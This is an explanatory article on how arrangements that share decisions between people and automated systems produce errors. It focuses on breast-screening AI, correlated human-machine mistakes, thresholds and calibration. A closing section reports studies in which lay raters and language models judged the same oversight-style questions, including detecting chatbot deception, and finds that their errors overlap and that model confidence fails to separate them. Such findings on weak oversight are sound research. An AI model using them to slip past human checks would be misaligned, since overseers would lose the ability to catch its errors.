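# How human-AI reading arrangements err when the AI is miscalibrated or shares human mistakes

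## What are the ways of sharing a decision between a person and a machine?

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices now often have both a person and an automated system assess the same case. For example, a radiologist and a program both examine a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), or a statistical tool scores a defendant and a judge decides on bail. How many of their mistakes affect the patient or defendant depends partly on how accurate the person and the system are, and partly on the arrangement between them, meaning who looks at the case, in what order, and whose judgment is enough to act on. A program's error that a person would catch in one arrangement can cause harm in another.

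A positive case has the condition being looked for, here cancer, and a negative case does not. A reader, who may be a person or a machine, flags a case by marking it as needing action or further review. The arrangement as a whole produces a miss when it lets a cancer pass and a false alarm when it recalls a healthy woman for more tests.

### One mammogram, five arrangements

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how routine screening in England works today. Two trained readers judge each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree, a further human judgement, called arbitration, settles the matter. Some centres arbitrate every recall, even when both readers agree. A program can be added to this process to score each mammogram for how likely it is to show cancer.

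In parallel reading, a radiologist and the program each judge a woman's mammogram without seeing the other's judgement. Under the either-flags rule, the clinic recalls her if at least one of them flags it. The radiologist may still spot a cancer that the program scores low. But if the program gives a healthy woman a high score, the clinic recalls her whatever the radiologist thought, and only the follow-up tests reveal the error. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found this rule in two of them. Six tested a more cautious version, in which a human arbitrates whenever the program and the radiologist disagree.

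In advisory reading, the radiologist opens the images with the program's marks and score on the screen or a click away. The radiologist reviews every case and alone decides it, so any machine error can still be corrected. But the marks may sway the radiologist, who can end up following the program's output, or its lack of marks, against the other evidence (automation bias).

In rule-out triage, the program scores the cases first and closes those it rates low-risk, and radiologists read only the rest. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the program closed between 20% and 70% of examinations, depending on the study. If a woman with cancer is among the closed cases, she gets an all-clear and nobody looks at her images. A mistakenly high score matters much less, because the images then go to a radiologist, as they would have without the program.

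Under deferral, the program also decides the cases at the top of the scale. It clears the cases it is confident are normal, recalls the ones it is confident are not, and passes the uncertain ones in between to a person. In one Danish simulation in the same review, the program cleared cases scoring below 5, recalled those scoring above 9.989 and left the rest to two radiologists. Engineers can also train a program when to defer. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) explains that in "learning to defer", they fit the model that predicts together with a second component that decides when to pass a case on. Either way, the radiologist can correct the program only where it was unsure, so its confident errors go uncorrected.

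With a human on the loop, the program reads the mammogram and issues the result, while a radiologist monitors the output and can hold back a letter or switch the system off. In theory the radiologist can correct any error, but they have to notice it in time, and a routine all-clear gives them no reason to look again. This arrangement is hypothetical for mammograms. Four studies in the review tested a program reading alone, but only as a benchmark, and Sossavi and colleagues left those results out of their pooled analysis because that setup has no direct counterpart in the clinic.

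| Arrangement | Who sees the case, and in what order | Who can act alone | Can a person correct a machine miss? | Can a person correct a machine false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading, either flags | Person and machine, separately | Either can recall; neither can clear | Yes, by flagging the case | No, unless the programme adds arbitration |
| Advisory reading | Machine, then a person with its output in view | The person | Yes | Yes |
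| Rule-out triage | Machine; then a person, for cases it leaves open | The machine can clear; the person decides the rest | No | Yes |
| Deferral | Machine; then a person, for cases it is unsure of | The machine can clear or recall; the person decides the middle | Only in the middle band | Only in the middle band |
| Human on the loop | Machine; a person watches results | The machine, until the person steps in | Only by noticing in time | Only by noticing in time |

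To correct a machine's error, a person must see the case and be able to reverse the result, and an arrangement can allow one without the other. Under the either-flags rule, which flags a mammogram if either the radiologist or the program does, the radiologist sees every mammogram but cannot overrule any of the program's false alarms.

Real screening services tend to mix these types. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways of using one AI program in a screening service in Aberdeen, using mammograms from 10,889 women. In the live part of the study, the researchers hid the program's output until two human readers had finished, then sent any case that the program had flagged but the humans had not recalled to an additional human review. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*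 (2026) describes a different hybrid, in which the program counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first, and a second human reads the cases where they disagree. In simulation, this removed up to 87% of second human readings.

The largest test so far is EDITH, a British randomised trial with a planned 660,000 women. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes one arm in which a program replaces the second reader and another in which the program scores the images first. In the latter, one expert reads the images with low scores and two read those with high scores, all with access to the program's verdict, and images with very high scores always go to arbitration. This arm combines triage with advisory reading, but the program closes no case on its own because a person still reads every image. Recruitment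 has begun in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

### What "human in the loop" promises

A system has a human in the loop if nothing happens in a case until a person has decided it. Of the five arrangements, only advisory reading meets this condition in every case. Institutions often use the reassuring phrase "human in the loop", but it describes a person's right to decide, not how often they overrule the machine.

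A Polish scheme for the unemployed shows how wide the gap can be. Under a reform of 2014, software sorted people at job centres into three groups on the basis of 24 pieces of data, and the group determined what help they could apply for. Clerks had the final say and could accept or refuse each result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which they overrode just under 1 in 100. Mostly they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. (The government afterwards moved to abolish the scheme by the end of 2019.)

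In the additional review in Aberdeen, the reviewers also had the final say, and they rejected 1,290 of the 1,345 cases the program flagged (96%). Two human readers had already cleared those women, so one would expect the reviewers to reject most of the flags. Still, this arrangement has the same label as one with an override rate below 1%.

Neither figure shows whether people corrected the right cases. A clerk who rejects one result in a hundred is doing an excellent job if those are the software's only errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk scoring in the criminal courts, found that judges override the tools at high rates, with little evidence on when the overrides make decisions better or worse. More worryingly, Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene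 on the least accurate recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when there is pressure to process many cases. The sensible check is probably the one in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which is to look at rejection rates together with the reasons given, the time spent and a review of individual cases, since a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either.

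### Ten thousand cases

To compare the arrangements, suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, so the prevalence (the share of positives) is 1%. Suppose also that a human reader and a machine perform equally well. Working alone, each misses 20 of the 100 positives and flags 5% of the 9,900 negatives, which is 495 false alarms.

Sensitivity is the share of positives that a reader or an arrangement flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of negatives it does not flag, here 95%. These shares have different denominators, which matters a great deal when the condition is rare. Our reader flags 575 cases, 80 rightly and 495 wrongly, so only about one flag in seven is correct even though the reader is right about 95% of the healthy cases. The rarity of the condition also makes plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, close to useless. A machine that never flagged anything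 would miss every cancer but still be right in 99% of these cases, a higher accuracy than the just under 95% achieved by our reader, who finds 80 of the cancers.

The example assumes that the machine doesn't affect how the human reads. It also doesn't specify which cases each gets wrong. Given their separate error rates, the machine could miss the same 20 cancers as the human or 20 entirely different ones.

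A prevalence of 1% is about right for Aberdeen, where ordinary double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, but Sossavi and colleagues give 0.5% as typical of European programmes that screen every two years. On specificity, Warren and colleagues found that at least one of two human readers had flagged 8.7% of the negatives, and that arbitration reduced this to 3.5%.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on which cases count as positive. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the initial screen, between screens, and at the next round. A program and one human reader, with arbitration, caught 92.3% of the cancers that screening had originally detected but fewer than 9% of the later ones, or 49.2% overall. The same readers may therefore be reported as having a sensitivity of 90% or 50%, and 80% is a figure chosen for convenience.

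### Calibration and discrimination

A program produces a score, and somebody chooses a threshold, also called an operating point, at or above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold brings fewer misses and more false alarms. The Aberdeen program's vendor set four thresholds. De Vries and colleagues ran the additional review at the second strictest and found 11 extra cancers, with an 11.3% rise in recalls. In their simulation, the strictest threshold would have limited the rise to 9.3% but missed one of those cancers. Statistics cannot determine whether that trade is worthwhile; as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write about the courts, choosing the threshold is a normative matter.

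Such a program can have poor discrimination, poor calibration, or both. Discrimination is how well its scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever the threshold. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how well results in use match what people take the scores or the threshold to mean. If a tool gives each prisoner in a released group a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% of the group should reoffend. If a clinic believes that its threshold flags 5% of healthy women, it should flag about 5% of them.

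Suppose a program gives every one of our 100 positives a higher score than any of the 9,900 negatives. Its AUC is 1 wherever the threshold is set, but its errors depend on the threshold. If the threshold is so low that the program flags half of all cases, it misses no cancers but raises 4,900 false alarms, about ten times as many as the mediocre reader above. At a higher threshold, where it flags exactly 100 cases, it makes no errors. At a still higher one, where it flags only 40, it misses 60 cancers.

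A program can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If it assigned each of the 10,000 cases a 1% chance of cancer, its estimates would match the actual rate of 1%, but no threshold could separate one case from another.

Fixing a bad ranking takes a better program, but a bad threshold can be fixed by changing a number, provided that someone has counted the errors and has the authority to make the change. These conditions aren't always met. In Aberdeen, the vendor recommended recalibration before the study began, but time and governance constraints ruled it out. Published evaluations often don't help, because a high AUC doesn't show whether the threshold is right and, at least for the risk tools used in courts, very few validation studies report calibration.

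### Why so much of the evidence comes from mammograms

Most countries with breast screening already had two readers per case and a rule for disagreements before AI was introduced. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes single reading as mainly an American practice. Where two people read each case, an AI program can replace one of them without other changes to the process, and researchers can run the program on years of stored images to see how the results would have differed. Follow-up eventually reveals most of the cancers that everyone missed. Britain also has a pressing reason to use AI, since Warren and colleagues put its shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%.

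The evidence is still limited, because 11 of the 13 studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review came from double-reading programmes and only two were prospective. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading and suggest against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline panel rated the certainty of the evidence for each as very low.

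Other fields use the same arrangements but have less evidence for judging them. An examination board can have a teacher and a program mark the same essay. A welfare agency can let software stop a benefit payment and leave an official to restore it. Staff who handle calls to child-welfare services may see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate a family. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, observed decisions with and without an algorithm's help but had to estimate what the algorithm would have done alone. With weapons, a person on the loop may be able to abort an attack that the system has begun, but may have very little time to notice an error.

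## How many errors does each rule for combining two readers produce?

In the example of 10,000 mammograms, a radiologist and a program each miss 20 of the 100 cancers and flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy women. If they read in parallel, the clinic needs a rule for combining their opinions into one decision. It can recall a woman if either reader flags her mammogram (the either-flags rule) or only if both do (the both-flag rule). Medical statisticians call these the OR and AND rules, or "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

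Rule-out triage amounts to a both-flag rule, though few clinics would describe it that way. The clinic recalls a woman only if the program does not rule out her case and the radiologist then flags it.

### If the errors are independent

The simplest assumption is that the two readers' errors are independent, so the program is equally likely to miss a cancer whether or not the radiologist missed it, and likewise for false alarms. The chance that both miss a given cancer is then 20% of 20%, or 4%.

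Under the either-flags rule, the clinic misses only the 4 cancers that both readers miss. Under the both-flag rule, it misses every cancer that at least one reader misses. The radiologist and the program each miss 20, including the 4 they share, so the clinic misses 20 + 20 − 4 = 36.

For the healthy women, the both-flag rule produces fewer errors. Each reader wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495 women. Both readers wrongly flag about 25 of the same women (5% of 495), and these are the only false alarms under the both-flag rule. Under the either-flags rule, the clinic recalls every woman wrongly flagged by at least one reader, which is 495 + 495 − 25, or about 965.

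Let m₁ and m₂ be the two readers' miss rates, and f₁ and f₂ the rates at which they flag negative cases. Let M be the share of positive cases that both miss, and F the share of negative cases that both flag.

| Rule | Share of positives missed | Share of negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | M | f₁ + f₂ − F |
| Both flag | m₁ + m₂ − M | F |

*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) uses equivalent formulas, written in terms of sensitivity and specificity. The formulas hold whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, M = m₁m₂ and F = f₁f₂.

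People often make that assumption for convenience. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that it simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers typically don't report how one test's errors depend on another's.

### Why separate reading does not make errors independent

Parallel reading does not guarantee independence, even though neither reader can influence the other. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) showed why in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They studied a computer aid for mammography that marked features worth examining but gave no verdict. In the procedure that best suited the aid's design, the radiologist first read the films alone, then looked at the program's marks and reconsidered.

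Strigini and colleagues split this work into two steps. In detection, the radiologist and the program both look for the relevant feature, and only one of them needs to notice it. In classification, the radiologist alone decides whether the feature looks like cancer. The clinic therefore misses a cancer if both readers overlook the feature or if the radiologist judges it harmless. If the two overlooked 4 of our 100 cancers and the radiologist then dismissed a tenth of the other 96, the clinic would miss about 14.

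They called this the parallel-detection model. Its detection step is an either-flags rule, and the chance that both readers fail at it is

M = m₁m₂ + c

where c is a covariance. It measures how far the two readers' chances of missing a cancer rise and fall together from one cancer to the next. Some cancers are plain to see and others are faint or look like normal tissue. Separate reading ensures that, on any one mammogram, the program's result doesn't alter the radiologist's chance of missing the cancer. But that chance depends on the mammogram, and so does the program's. If we learn that the program missed a cancer, we have some evidence that the cancer was a hard one, and so that the radiologist may have missed it too.

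Suppose that a third of the 100 cancers are hard, and that each reader misses 60% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each reader then misses 20 cancers, as before, but both miss the same 12, which is 36% (60% of 60%) of the hard ones. If their misses were independent across all 100 cancers, both would miss only 4. The two readers never communicated, and the 8 extra shared misses come entirely from the mix of easy and hard cases.

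The covariance can also be negative, which means that cancers that are hard for one reader tend to be easy for the other. In the extreme case, each reader finds everything the other misses, and the clinic misses nothing. Strigini and colleagues concluded that a program that was especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it was much worse on most others. In our example, a program that missed 40 cancers, independently of the radiologist, would leave 8 misses under the either-flags rule, compared with 12 for a program that misses only 20 but tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologist. So if two programs produce the same number of false alarms, a clinic may do better to buy the one that is less sensitive on its own.

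For mammograms, the covariance is probably positive, because lesions that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes.

Strigini and colleagues doubted their own model because radiologists may not detect and classify in two distinct steps, and may judge a feature differently if the program found it. They were also unsure whether anyone could estimate the covariance in practice. They then proposed a second model, which lets the program's output affect the radiologist in any way. The point about difficulty still holds, because it requires only that there be two readers and that some cases be harder than others for both.

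### What a correlation of 0.5 does

The size of a covariance depends on the error rates, which makes it awkward to interpret. Statisticians therefore often rescale it to a correlation:

ρ = c / √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The correlation between the two readers' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the readers make exactly the same errors. Positives and negatives have separate correlations, as in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, which need not be equal. For simplicity, let both be 0.5.

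With miss rates of 20%, the square root is 0.16 and the covariance is 0.08. Adding the 0.04 expected by chance gives 0.12, so both readers miss 12% of the cancers, as in the example with the hard third. For false alarms, the square root is 0.0475 and the covariance is 0.02375. Adding the 0.0025 expected by chance gives 0.02625, so both readers flag 2.625% of the healthy women, or about 260.

| | One reader | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Lowest and highest possible |
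|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags: misses | 20 | 4 | 12 | 0 to 20 |
| Either flags: false alarms | 495 | 965 | 730 | 495 to 990 |
| Both flag: misses | 20 | 36 | 28 | 20 to 40 |
| Both flag: false alarms | 495 | 25 | 260 | 0 to 495 |

Correlation between the readers' errors brings the results of both rules closer to those of a single reader. The either-flags rule then raises fewer false alarms, but it misses three times as many cancers, which undermines a clinic's reason for adopting it. The both-flag rule misses fewer cancers, but it raises ten times as many false alarms, even though clinics choose it to spare healthy women.

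The rise is tenfold because 5% of 5% is only 0.25%, and even a modest overlap between the two readers' errors adds far more than that. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that the both-flag rule tends to raise the share of recalled women who have cancer and the either-flags rule to lower it. In our clinic, that share is 14% with a single reader. A clinic that assumed independent errors would expect the both-flag rule to raise it to 72% (64 of 89), but at a correlation of 0.5 the extra false recalls hold it to 22% (72 of 332).

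Under the either-flags rule, the second reader can add only cancers that the first missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the people whom the first called negative. Our program finds 80% of all cancers, but of the 20 that the radiologist missed, it finds 16 if the errors are independent and only 8 if the correlation is 0.5.

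These results don't depend on the particular numbers. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version for a program with a fixed threshold and a radiologist whose threshold can vary. They measured performance by the area under the curve, over the range of false-alarm rates that the arrangement can reach. For several standard families of joint distributions, a higher correlation between the two readers on cancers makes the either-flags rule perform worse and the both-flag rule better. A higher correlation on healthy women does the opposite. An either-flags arrangement therefore works better when the two readers miss different cancers but wrongly flag the same healthy women.

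### What the separate error rates can and cannot settle

A clinic considering a program often knows how accurate the program is and how accurate its radiologists are, but not how their errors overlap. It can still put limits on the result. Two readers can't both miss more cancers than the better of them misses alone. The overlap can't be negative either, and if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. Hence

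max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ M ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

and the same holds for F, with f₁ and f₂ in place of the miss rates.

These limits, shown in the last column of the table above, are wide. At best, our two readers under the either-flags rule miss no cancers and raise 495 false alarms, the same number as one reader alone. At worst, they miss 20 cancers and raise 990 false alarms. The clinic would then have paid for a second reader who caught no additional cancers and doubled the number of healthy women recalled. Each reader's published sensitivity and specificity would be the same in both cases.

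Assuming independence is optimistic for misses under the either-flags rule, because it gives 4 on a scale from 0 to 20. The correlation between these two readers' misses can fall only to −0.25 but can rise to 1. If the readers differ in skill, the upper limit is lower. When one misses 10% of cancers and the other 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.67, even if the worse reader misses every cancer that the better reader misses. A correlation of 0.67 may look like moderate overlap, but it is the most these two readers can have.

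Hudak and colleagues use an odds ratio partly to avoid this problem, because its possible range doesn't shift with the error rates. It is the number of cases both readers get right times the number both get wrong, divided by the number only the first reader gets wrong times the number only the second gets wrong. For our cancers at a correlation of 0.5, this is (72 × 12) / (8 × 8), or 13.5, compared with 1 if the errors were independent.

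They applied their method to 11 studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. Each sign alone detected about a third of the affected cases. If the signs were independent, the either-flags rule should detect 58%. Allowing for their overlap lowered the estimate to 41%, not much better than the 35% for the thigh bone alone. The odds ratio among affected cases was about 61, with a very wide margin of uncertainty, so the two signs overlapped even more than our two readers do.

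In their other example, assuming independence caused a much smaller error. They combined a clinical prediction score with a rapid antigen test for group A streptococcus throat infections, and the assumption raised the estimated sensitivity of the either-flags rule only from 95.6% to 96.8%. A plausible reason for the difference is that the lengths of two bones are closely related, while a clinical score and an antigen test draw on different evidence. A radiologist and a program looking at the same mammogram are probably more like the two bones, though how much more would have to be measured.

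Repeating a test is like using the same reader twice. Fanshawe and colleagues examined repeat stool tests for bowel cancer in 1,309 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers. The second missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity under the either-flags rule stayed at 90%, while the repeat added 48 false alarms. If the errors had been independent, sensitivity would have been 99%. Ten cancers are too few to establish much, and the 95% confidence interval for the observed sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%, but the example shows that repeating a test may not catch what it missed the first time.

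To replace such assumptions with an estimate, researchers have to run both readers on the same cases and report how often both were right, both were wrong or they disagreed, separately for positives and negatives. All 11 ultrasound studies assessed both signs, but only five reported this full breakdown. Where these data are missing, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. For the stool test, correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would give sensitivities of 96.8%, 94.5% and 92.2%.

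### What a second reader is worth

If a clinic with one reader adds a second, equally good one under the either-flags rule, the share of positives it saves is

m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

and the share of negatives it additionally recalls is

f(1 − f)(1 − ρ)

If the two readers' errors are independent, the second reader catches 16 cancers that the first misses and adds 470 false alarms. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both numbers halve, to 8 cancers and 235 false alarms. In both cases, the second reader adds about 29 false alarms for each extra cancer caught.

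The correlation between the readers' errors does change how much reading it takes to catch each additional cancer. The second reader still has to read 10,000 mammograms, which is 625 per additional cancer caught if the errors are independent and 1,250 if the correlation is 0.5.

The ratio stays at 29 extra false alarms per extra cancer caught only if the correlation between the readers' errors is the same for cancers and healthy women. In one set of mammograms, Mastrianni and colleagues found correlations between radiologists' and a program's scores of 0.40 for cancers and 0.09 for healthy women. These are correlations between scores, not errors, so they don't carry over directly. Still, if the errors had correlations of 0.4 and 0.1, our second reader would catch about 10 more cancers and raise 423 more false alarms, or 44 per extra cancer. This pattern is unfavourable for an either-flags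 rule because the readers tend to miss the same cancers but raise false alarms for different women.

Whether 29 false alarms are a fair price for a cancer depends on how bad each error is. For any arrangement,

expected cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm) + (readings × cost of a reading)

Leave out the cost of reading for now. The either-flags and both-flag rules give the same result whenever the readers agree, so only their disagreements matter in choosing between them. The either-flags rule is cheaper if

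cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > negatives in dispute / positives in dispute

With independent errors, our readers disagree about 940 healthy women and 32 women with cancer. With a correlation of 0.5, they disagree about 470 and 16. The ratio is about 29 both times. (A clinic can also send the disputed cases to arbitration, in which case neither rule applies.)

The table below shows total costs in units of one false alarm.

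| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | One reader | Either flags, independent | Both flag, independent | Either flags, correlation 0.5 | Both flag, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 695 | 1,005 | 385 | 850 | 540 |
| 30 | 1,095 | 1,085 | 1,105 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 2,495 | 1,365 | 3,625 | 1,930 | 3,060 |

Choosing the wrong rule can be much worse than having no second reader. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, adding an independent second reader under the both-flag rule raises the total harm from errors by 45%. Correlation between the readers' errors reduces both the harm from the wrong rule and the benefit from the right one.

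In breast screening, a missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to some further tests and a worrying wait. Most people would probably put the ratio above 29, which favours the either-flags rule. When software stops benefit payments on suspicion of fraud, a false alarm may leave a family without money for food, while a miss costs the agency one improper payment. The ratio could easily be below 1 in that case, so requiring both readers to agree looks much more sensible.

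The break-even point also depends on prevalence. If only 0.5% of the women had cancer, as in a typical European programme, the break-even point would rise from 29 to about 59. The readers would be just as accurate as before, but there would be half as many cancers to catch and slightly more healthy women to recall by mistake. A rule that suits a high-risk clinic may therefore be wrong for general screening.

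A single reader can be the best option once the cost of reading is included. The table leaves out that cost, and there one reader is never best, because whenever adding a second reader under one rule does harm, adding the same reader under the other rule helps. If each reading costs a fiftieth as much as a false alarm, reading everything a second time costs as much as 200 false alarms. With independent errors, a single reader is then best if a miss is as bad as 17 to 42 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5, this range widens to between 4 and 54, because highly correlated readers duplicate more of each other's work.

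A clinic can reduce the cost of the second reading in two ways. Under the both-flag rule, the second reader needs to look only at the 575 cases that the first one flagged, since the rest can't lead to a recall. This saves so much work that, at a correlation of 0.5, the both-flag rule beats a single reader whenever a miss is worth less than about 28 false alarms, up from 4 when the second reader looks at every case. (This assumes that the second reader judges the cases as they would without knowing that someone had flagged them.) The either-flags rule allows no such saving, because the second reader must look at the 9,425 cases that the first one passed. But if the second reader is a program that costs almost nothing per mammogram, the clinic can run it on every case, and even a program that repeats many of the radiologist's mistakes may be worth having. The main drawback is then the extra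 false alarms.

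## How often do people and machines fail on the same cases?

We assumed the correlation of 0.5 between our two readers' errors. To find the real figure, researchers count how often both readers get the same case wrong.

### The paired table

The four-cell table below shows the counts for the 100 cancers in our example at a correlation of 0.5.

| | Program finds it | Program misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
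| Radiologist finds it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Radiologist misses it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The clinic draws up a second table for the healthy women.

The correlation can be calculated directly from the table as a fraction. The numerator is the product of the two cells in which the readers agree (72 × 12) minus the product of the two in which they disagree (8 × 8). The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals (80 × 20 × 80 × 20). The result is 800 / 1,600, or 0.5, the same as from the covariance formula.

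Most clinic managers will find a correlation of 0.5 harder to interpret than the percentage of the machine's errors that the person gets right. The program misses 20 cancers here, and the radiologist finds 8 of them, or 40%. Of the 80 that the program finds, the radiologist finds 72, or 90%. If the errors were independent, both figures would be 80%.

### Few cancers and uncertain answers

The 40% is based on very few cases. At a prevalence of 1%, a clinic has to read 10,000 mammograms to collect 100 cancers, and the program misses only 20 of those. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 20 runs from 22% to 61%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the clinic would need 20,000 mammograms for an equally imprecise estimate. A program that missed fewer cancers would make the estimate even less precise.

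The table also depends on how the clinic learns which women have cancer. Suppose only women flagged by at least one reader have a biopsy. The 12 cancers that both readers missed then go undiscovered and are left out of the table. The program missed 8 of the remaining 88, and the radiologist found all 8. The correlation is now −0.1, and each reader seems to catch every cancer the other misses. Following the women for several years reveals many of the missing cancers, but an evaluation done sooner will tend to understate the overlap.

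Many tasks have no equivalent of a biopsy, so researchers use human judgement as the reference standard. If the panel that sets the standard makes a mistake, a human reader who makes the same mistake counts as right and a machine that avoids it counts as wrong. For *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three people read 651 short descriptions of grants to American universities and decided whether each was for research. All three agreed on only 77% of them, and they settled the rest together. The estimated total of research grants, about $13.5 billion, varied by $3.93 billion depending on whose reading counted as correct. This was 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, the usual measure of uncertainty from reading only a sample.

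Even when a biopsy confirms a cancer, someone has to decide what counts as finding it. A radiologist may recall a woman because of a harmless spot and overlook the tumour elsewhere in the same breast. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared two ways of scoring this, using one commercial program and 1,258 human readers. When flagging the correct breast was enough, the program's sensitivity was 88.7% and the humans' average was 87.5%. When only flagging the tumour itself counted, the program's sensitivity fell to 87.5% and the humans' average to 83.2%. Changing the scoring rule therefore moves cases between cells of the paired table, and it moves more of them for humans than for the program.

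### People and language models on the same questions

The largest recent measurements come from two studies with some of the same researchers. In both, people and language models answered the same questions. Many of the questions resemble tasks in overseeing an AI system, such as judging whether a chatbot is deceiving its user.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (May 2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 questions from nine sources, 420 lay participants and one model, GPT-5-mini. They tested ways of combining human and model answers on 952 of the questions, taking the majority answer of about three people as the human answer. The human answers were right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect choice between the two could add no more than that to the model's score. The best rules,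 which used the human answer only when the model was unsure and the people were surer, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from zero (Xu and colleagues put the chance of detecting it at 5.4%).

In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed with *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which used 35,613 individual judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They picked datasets on which models still make many mistakes, so people and models were much closer in accuracy. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

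| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

On held-out test questions, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the human raters' errors and Sonnet's. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The raters were right on 76% of the questions Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong.

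Some of that correlation comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. On questions about whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, the raters scored 85% and Sonnet scored 78%. On reasoning puzzles, the raters scored 40% and Sonnet scored 49%. The overlap may be smaller within a single kind of task. The raters were also lay people working in groups of three, and a specialist working alone in a clinic might share more or fewer of a model's mistakes.

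Choosing whichever of the raters and Sonnet was right on each question would have scored 78.0%, but no real method came close. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. With all the test questions pooled, a fitted rule for choosing between unassisted raters and Sonnet scored 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone, out of a possible gain of about 12.

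Such a rule gains only if it picks the person more often on questions where only the person is right than on questions where only the model is right. Confidence was a poor guide to telling these questions apart. The AUC of Sonnet's stated confidence, meaning the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.73. In Xu and colleagues' three deception datasets, the AUC for GPT-5-mini was about 0.5, no better than chance. A useful combination therefore needs both low overlap in errors and a way to tell whether the person or the model is right.

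The individual disagreements in the October study suggest that some of the apparent complementarity was a difference in thresholds. Among the robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the raters refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 2 that the raters accepted. But the raters also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that the raters accepted. On a set of reports about insider trading, Sonnet was stricter, catching 4 deceptive reports that the raters missed but wrongly flagging 31 honest ones that they cleared. In both cases, the stricter reader caught more and raised more false alarms, and moving the other reader's threshold could partly reproduce this pattern. Thresholds don't explain everything, since the raters were also right in 20 of their 28 disagreements with Gemini, the other model in the study, on unsafe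 robot tasks, while the two were about even on safe ones.

Both teams also gave people help from a model. Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

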